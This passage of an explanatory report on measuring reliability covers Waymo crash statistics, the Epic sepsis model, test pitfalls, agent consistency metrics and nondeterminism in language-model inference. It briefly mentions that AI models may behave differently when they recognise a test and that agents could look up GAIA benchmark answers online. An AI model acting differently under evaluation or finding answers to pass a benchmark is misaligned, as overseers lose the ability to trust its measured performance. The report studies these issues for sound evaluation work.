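A contributor to a mailing list on system safety called the resulting timescales silly and asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use, so the public would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was available.

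By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, very close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million. But that requirement applies only if nobody died. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo's headline results also group deaths with serious injuries. Its mileage alone therefore doesn't show that its cars match the human death rate.

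The record supports much stronger claims about injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, it reports 95% fewer, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The percentage is uncertain because it rests on only three crashes, but the upper end of the 95% interval for that count is about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85% if the human figure is right.

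The human crash rate takes more judgement to estimate than the driverless one. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, while people leave an estimated 32% of injury crashes unreported, so the company scales up the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of human crashes would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

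An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall than for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

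Waymo's cars therefore seem to injure people much less often than average human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. A 95% fall in the worst crashes makes a lower death rate likely, assuming the few serious crashes that remain are not unusually deadly.

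### Ways to go beyond the tests

Every method of claiming more than a clean test supports adds an assumption of this kind.

The most general method combines the test with earlier evidence. In the Bayesian approach that Littlewood and Strigini prefer, a person's prior belief about the failure rate works much like earlier test data with *a* failures in *b* hours. After *x* failures in *t* further hours, the expected rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). Someone whose prior belief is equivalent to one failure in a million hours, and who then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, expects one failure in 1,001,000 hours, so almost all of that person's confidence predates the test.

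The prior belief therefore has to be well founded. Basing it on similar products means assuming that the new one resembles them in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced ten very reliable products out of ten, and nobody knows anything else about it, they put the chance that the next will be as reliable at 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be.

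Strigini considers using prior evidence more realistic than looking only at miles driven, since nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions. But he says that confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

Stress tests concentrate on the cases where errors are most likely. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a mole partly hidden by a tattoo, and any errors the checker makes are on these photographs. Then 300 tests on them without an error support an error rate below 1% for such photographs, and below 1 in 100,000 overall. Ordinary testing would need 300,000 photographs to support the same overall claim. The smaller test is enough only if the testers know how common the hard cases are and have found all of them. It would miss an error that occurs only on moles beside a surgical scar, for example.

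Mechanical engineers can often justify such an assumption, because a beam that holds a heavy load will normally hold a light one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no equivalent of load. It tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs that nobody would have expected to be difficult, so they consider stress testing more useful for finding bugs than for estimating a failure rate.

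Another shortcut is to multiply the error rates of redundant checkers, which assumes that their errors are independent. If two checkers each miss 10% of melanomas independently, only 1% will get past both. But if both struggle with the same pale moles, the figure could be as high as 10%. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report the same problem for AI agents built on the same model and warn against multiplying their failure rates.

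A newer method extrapolates from the test queries most likely to produce an error. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies it to harmful responses that might appear only after millions of queries. The method estimates each test query's probability of producing such a response, even when that probability is far too small for one to show up in a few attempts. The highest probabilities in the sample rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows, so a fitted curve can forecast how high they will get in a much larger set.

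For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing instructions for a weapon, while the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The model may never have given those instructions in testing, but the trend is a reason for concern before releasing it to millions of people. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, and that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. The second assumption is more doubtful than the first if some users deliberately search for harmful responses.

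### What makes a measured rate wrong

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It does not correct for a faulty test, and a larger sample can make a wrong estimate look more trustworthy by narrowing the interval.

The most basic fault is that the test cases don't match the intended range of use. Suppose the checker errs on 1% of sharp photographs and 10% of blurred ones. If 5% of the test photographs are blurred, its expected error rate in the test is 1.45%, and with 10,000 photographs the interval runs from about 1.2% to 1.7%. If 40% of users' photographs are blurred, the true rate is 4.6%. No amount of extra testing on the same mix would reveal this. An AI model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it recognises the test.

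Leaked test cases, such as photographs of a patient who also appears in the training data, make a system look more accurate than it is. The problem is broader for language models, because their training text comes largely from the internet, where many tests and their answers are available. If a system has a true error rate of 10% but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, its measured rate will be about 7%. Testers can avoid this by using new or private cases, but these cost more and make the result harder for outsiders to check.

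Both the rule of three and the usual interval formulas assume independent cases. Suppose 300 test photographs come from only 30 patients, ten from each. If the checker always gets a patient's photographs either all right or all wrong, the test has only 30 independent cases, and a result with no errors supports an error rate below 10% instead of below 1%. When results within a group are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With ten photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 photographs count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%. For the same reason, ten attempts at one task shouldn't be counted as ten separate tasks, though they are useful for measuring consistency.

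Repeating a test until the system passes also undermines the result. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. If its developers run 20 separate batches of 300 and report only the best, the chance that at least one batch has no errors is about 63%. This can happen without any intent to deceive if a team makes a trivial change after each failure and counts the next batch as a test of a new system.

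Errors in the answer key can raise or lower the measured error rate. In one benchmark for AI agents, 24 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks had errors. With that many errors, a score may reflect the benchmark as much as the agent. Even a few wrong answers in the key matter when the error rate being measured is low. If 2% of the diagnoses in the checker's test set are wrong, a perfect checker will appear to make errors on 2% of cases, and testing it on more photographs will not support a claim of "below 1%". A checker that has learned the same mistakes from its training data will score better than the perfect one. Testers can therefore trust a very low measured error rate only if the answer key's own error rate is even lower.

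A sound estimate can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim holds only for the exact configuration tested. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate the earlier evidence, and the affected parts then need retesting. This makes it hard to accumulate evidence about a frequently updated product. Waymo approves its software release by release, so its 271 million miles were driven by many versions. They are good evidence about the current version only if the updates have not made the driving worse.

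## Testing whether performance holds across inputs and repeated attempts

A measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test, so the provider has to state those conditions and check whether performance holds across them. It also matters whether a system that handles a task today will handle the same task tomorrow, and a single accuracy figure cannot show this.

### Stating the intended range of use

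Makers of driving systems call the intended range of use an operational design domain. It sets out where and when a system may drive itself, for example on mapped city streets at up to 45 miles per hour, but not in snow. The invented skin-cancer checker needs something similar:

| | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults of any skin tone | Children |
| Moles | Single moles on open skin | Moles under nails, tattoos or scars |
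| Photographs | Sharp, evenly lit, from a listed phone | Blurred or filtered pictures |
| Use | Deciding whether to see a doctor | Deciding to refuse a biopsy |

Most of these entries should be checkable. "Good lighting" is open to interpretation, but software can measure a photograph's brightness and sharpness before accepting it.

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of conditions and evidence. They also apply this to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as browsers and databases. The range stated for an agent should include the tools it depends on and the changes and attacks it is likely to face.

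A provider can make a system look better by narrowing the range. If the checker misses many melanomas on dark skin, excluding dark skin raises its declared sensitivity, but people with dark skin may use it anyway or be left with no tool. It would help if providers also estimated what share of likely users and inputs the range excludes.

### Testing inside the range and at its edges

Tests inside the range should cover every condition, including the uncommon ones, but there are soon too many combinations to test. Four conditions with five levels each give 625 combinations, and testing each with 300 photographs would take 187,500 photographs. Pan and colleagues suggest experimental designs that vary several conditions at once and spread the tests over the whole range. These designs need far fewer cases but work best if performance changes fairly smoothly between the tested points.

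Testers can find the limits of a system's operating range by making one condition steadily worse. Suppose the checker's sensitivity is 91% on sharp photographs, 90% with slight blur, 84% with moderate blur and 60% with heavy blur. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 85%, the range has to end at slight blur. If sensitivity had dropped straight from 90% to 60%, the provider would want a wider safety margin, because a small error in measuring blur could then lead the checker to miss many melanomas.

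Good results in clean conditions can be a poor guide to performance in messier ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents on clean tasks and on the same tasks with realistic hazards added. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model no longer solved on any of its four attempts, so retrying would not have recovered it.

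### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back

A stated range protects people only if something stops them from using the system outside it. Checking images for blur is simple. For less obvious problems, developers can use a detector that compares new inputs with the training data and flags any that look very different.

The detector also makes errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 photographs fall outside the checker's range, and the checker is wrong about 1% of photographs inside the range and 30% of those outside it. Without a detector, the checker makes about 39 errors. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 unsuitable photographs and wrongly rejects 5% of the suitable ones reduces this to about 12. But it also turns away 135 people, 45 of whom had suitable photographs.

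What happens to those 135 people determines whether the detector has made them safer. The checker could ask for a better photograph and, if that also fails, advise them to see a doctor. It should not report "no melanoma found", which many people would take to mean they don't have melanoma. Driving systems have a harder problem because they cannot just switch off on a motorway. They have to bring the car to a safe place to stop, or hand over to a driver who may need several seconds to understand the situation.

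Pan and colleagues would count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that it cannot support a conclusion and declines to answer or asks a person. This is reasonable, but on that definition alone a system that declined everything could look perfectly reliable, so the provider needs to report how often the system declines as well as how often it errs. Pan and colleagues also recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging up to pausing the system, asking for human confirmation or cutting it off.

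### Watching for drift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the cases it handles in use. When conditions change gradually after release, researchers usually call it drift. For example, new phone cameras might change the photographs that the checker receives, or doctors might revise what they count as melanoma.

Comparing new photographs with old ones can reveal the first kind of change early, without any diagnoses. It will miss the second kind, because the photographs look the same as before. To catch that, the provider must compare the checker's results with later diagnoses, which may take months to arrive and may never arrive for people the checker clears. Running a fixed set of test cases every week can reveal a faulty software update, but it will not detect changes in the outside world.

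Monitoring also needs enough verified cases to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose the checker normally errs on 1% of photographs, doctors verify 1,000 a month, and the provider investigates whenever they find 17 or more errors. The provider will get a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the provider has a 78% chance of noticing within a month. With only 100 verified photographs a month and a similar rate of false alarms, that chance falls to about 14%.

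Real failures often come in clusters, which makes trends harder to see. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 "disengagements" that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a driverless car under test leaves self-driving mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest statistical model predicts. After a correction for this, the fall was indistinguishable from no change. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI still showed a decline.

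### The Epic sepsis model

A model's performance in use can differ greatly from its developer's figures, as it did for a hospital model that estimates the risk of sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk several times an hour.

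Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

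The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

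*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters. The study tested the same model on 77,582 stays in Michigan, keeping the alert threshold fixed but changing which of the model's scores counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
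| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent if it gets credit for alerts about patients whom doctors are already treating, but it did slightly worse than guessing on patients for whom an alert could have led to earlier treatment. Some decline is expected because less information is available early in a stay, but a later version of the model declined much less in a similar comparison.

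*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that each hospital should do. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and it cannot explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Although the 183 patients are a real benefit, finding them took 6,971 alerts, about 38 per patient.

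*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan's poor result was not an exception. Nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between the sites rather than chance, so even a sound figure from one hospital would have been of little use in predicting performance at another.

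Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had done so. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Measured against the moment clinicians first acted, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

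The new version still performs very differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected.

Epic also advises against using Version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. Those patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 therefore leaves out nearly a third of its sepsis patients.

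Alerts can also distort later measurements of accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may count as a sepsis case partly because of those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the switch added little distortion. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

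### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Even on inputs well inside the range, a system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Two AI agents could each complete 90% of tasks but fail in different ways. A steady agent always fails the same 10% of tasks, while an erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task each time it tries.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
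| Success on one attempt at a random task | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all of five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Success on at least one of five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For the erratic agent, every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. With only a few attempts per task, the measured score tends to be too high, because the agent will succeed on every attempt at some tasks by luck. With five attempts per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average.

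If the two agents each attempt 1,000 different tasks once, each fails about 100 times, so they are equally risky. Their risks differ when tasks repeat or when somebody can respond to a failure.

A company that deploys an agent will usually prefer one that fails the same tasks each time to one whose failures vary. Testing can reveal the tasks it fails consistently, and the company can then give them to staff while engineers look for the cause. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument, which is strong if the company can recognise the failing tasks in advance. If those tasks have nothing obvious in common, the company may discover each one only after something has gone wrong.

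Someone who can check the result may prefer the erratic agent, since a second attempt will usually work. A programmer who can test the agent's code, for example, loses only some time when an attempt fails. But checking afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable when it works alone.

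Consistent failure can be worse than erratic failure for the people affected. If an airline's agent always misreads a certain kind of name, it will refuse the same passengers' refunds every time they ask. If the agent fails at random, a second request will probably succeed. Random failure is less fair in another way, because two passengers with identical claims can get different answers. It also gives fraudsters a reason to repeat a request until the agent makes a mistake.

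Current models differ in how consistently they succeed across repeated attempts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five runs at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 also earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47, compared with 36), but GPT-6 Astra earned them on all five runs for more tasks (15, compared with nine). A user who can verify several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt at a task to be right may value GPT-6 Astra's consistency.

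### Success on every attempt

A model's average accuracy can look stable across repeated attempts while its individual answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. One small model, Llama-3-8B, scored about 59% overall each time, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 53% of the questions. A larger model, Mixtral, answered 99% of the questions consistently, but it consistently got 29% of the questions wrong.

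Researchers who test agents therefore often also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. The gap between them is the chance that an agent succeeds on some of the k attempts but not all.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. An attempt passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

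| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for only about 0.03% of tasks. Its actual rate is much higher, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which makes it more like the steady agent than the erratic one. Kimi-K3's average success rate is less than ten points lower, but its rate of succeeding on all 20 attempts is about 30 points lower.

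If a system succeeds in all 20 attempts at a task, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on that task is below about 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Even on easy tasks, models are less accurate across varied and repeated questions than on single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It used four versions of each question and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each, for 16 answers in total. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but on average they would get all 16 answers right only an estimated 85.8% of the time. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

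These figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual human volunteers answered the final test's questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks require many successes in a row within a single attempt. If a task has N steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and any error is fatal, the task succeeds with probability pᴺ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to make at most one error in about 950 steps.

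*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and errors can depend on each other. If the agent in the example noticed and fixed four out of five errors, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 82%.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of short tasks when each was given separately. If every task in a chain succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference may come from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result in a chain. The rest may come from the model's ability to carry on after a mistake.

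Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an older coding agent, based on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes from such evidence that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

It is difficult to tell whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that the fall in agents' success rates on longer tasks might be explained by a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

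*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that pooled results from many different tasks cannot show how an agent's risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average risk is 5.5% at the start. After 30 minutes the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining runs is only about 1.5%, even though the risk within each task has not changed. Researchers have to follow repeated runs of the same task to find out whether its risk changes over time.

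Accuracy on single steps or short tasks is therefore no substitute for testing an agent on the full-length tasks it will be deployed to do. It could overestimate or underestimate the agent's performance on those tasks.

### What the Princeton study of agents found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined several of these tests in one study. They use "reliability" more broadly than the Guidelines do, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors.

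Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They measured robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was.

The Princeton project's main finding is that accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months but reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The apparent size of the reliability gains depends partly on the scale. On the project's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. Moving from 0.69 to 0.87 removes more than half of the distance to a perfect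 score. Agents that fail consistently also raise the low end of the reliability range. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

The agents coped well with failing tools but less well with reworded instructions. On the dashboard, the scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the weakest agent lost about a quarter of its successes when the instructions were reworded. The good results on failing tools may reflect mild tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* reports much larger losses, which suggests that harsher conditions still cause serious trouble. Rabanser and colleagues say that the changes they tested cover only some of those agents meet in practice.

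Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches their results more closely. Their ability to tell which tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer of the airline's rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. On multiple-choice questions, however, Pinhanez and colleagues found that inconsistency was mostly a problem of small models. The two results are compatible, because a multiple-choice question leaves little room for different approaches. A weak agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing hard tasks.

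The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study also includes only 26 airline tasks, which is a small sample no matter how often each agent repeats them.

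The published version also corrects the formula for outcome consistency, which previously gave a task a score of zero unless all five attempts agreed. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find the answers to GAIA tasks, including through online copies of the benchmark.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it could not show whether later models such as GPT-6 Astra had closed the gap. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

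### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two imperfect agents can have the same accuracy and fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

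The mathematics partly supports the objection. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 75% accuracy it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, but at 99% it must be at least 0.96. As agents approach perfect accuracy, outcome consistency adds less information beyond accuracy itself.

A small difference in consistency can matter a lot when an agent repeats a task many times. Suppose two agents are both 99% accurate, and each has to do the same job every day for 100 days. One always fails the same 1% of jobs, so it has a 99% chance of succeeding on all 100 days if the job is picked at random. The other has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the job, so its chance of succeeding on all 100 days is only 37%. For work like this, the buyer should ask how likely the agent is to succeed on every repetition the job will need.

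## Making a run repeatable

An agent with high outcome consistency gets the same result, success or failure, on every attempt at a task, but it may still use different words and take different steps each time. Someone who has to explain a particular failure needs to reproduce that exact run.

### What repeatability is for

When an airline's AI agent refunds the wrong passenger, engineers are more likely to find the cause and confirm a fix if they can repeat the run. But a fix that changes the model or its instructions also changes the calculation, so the failing run may come out differently by luck. Engineers should therefore replay the old failure to find its cause, then test the repaired system on many fresh runs to see whether the failure rate has fallen.

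Repeatability also lets outsiders check claims, such as a supplier's statement that it is running the model it advertises. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that some companies serving the Kimi K2 model to customers achieved only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure of how the model used tools. It also mentions a bug that stopped Anthropic's models from choosing the most likely words and went undetected for weeks.

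These purposes call for different standards. Suppose a tester sends a model the same harmful request 1,000 times, and it complies 12 times.

- **Identical bits:** a second test produces the same 1,000 replies, down to the last digit of the underlying calculation.
- **The same distribution:** the replies differ, but the model complies at the same underlying rate. If that rate is 1.2%, a fresh thousand attempts will usually include between 6 and 19 failures.
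- **The same conclusion:** another laboratory writes its own harmful requests and reaches the same finding, for example that this model complies more often than its predecessor.

An incident investigator wants a rerun to produce bit-for-bit identical output, while an engineer confirming a fix needs to compare distributions of results. For a published safety claim, a new study that reaches the same conclusion is usually the most convincing, because an exact repeat also repeats any flaw in the original test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds a looser standard for everyday use, "semantic stability", which lets the wording vary as long as the meaning or the task outcome stays the same.

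### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

This kind of randomness is deliberate and easy to control. The computer generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that even a sampled run is repeatable if the seed, the model, its input and the details of the calculation all stay the same.

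The details of the calculation often don't stay the same, because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The exact value of 10²⁰ + 0.1 has 22 digits, but the usual format keeps only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost in the upper line. In the lower line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They also added the same eight numbers in many orders and got 102 different totals.

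Such differences are usually far too small to change a word, but they can matter when two words are almost equally likely. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can put "butter" first even at temperature 0, and the model then chooses every later token based on different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but for most requests almost nothing matched after the first difference.

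The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and it divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so each user gets varying answers even though the server is deterministic given everything that all its users send. A common alternative explanation is that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. He rejects this for language models, because the operations they use to generate text give identical results whenever the entire batch is identical.

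*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can also change a model's responses. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can make a long chain of thought diverge.

Besides arithmetic, two other things can make runs differ. A company may update a model without changing its name, so the same request goes to a different system. An agent's environment can also change between runs. For example, a web page gets a new paragraph, a database gets a new row, or a tool takes too long to reply and the agent tries something else. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed can't prevent any of these changes.

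### Batch invariance

To measure the effect of batches, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but the answers diverged further after it.

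The remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result whatever its batch size. A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. Three operations need new kernels because they add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones.

When a model computes attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 if four cores are free, or two groups of 500 if only two are. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same group size, such as 256, so it makes three groups of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is. The order of addition therefore never changes. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

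Batch-invariant kernels made generation slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improvement to attention cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with ordinary kernels.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the purpose. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. With ordinary kernels, the load changed the text of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone comparing average scores could ignore this variation, but someone investigating one of those 33 answers would have to account for it.

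### Cheaper ways to get the same result

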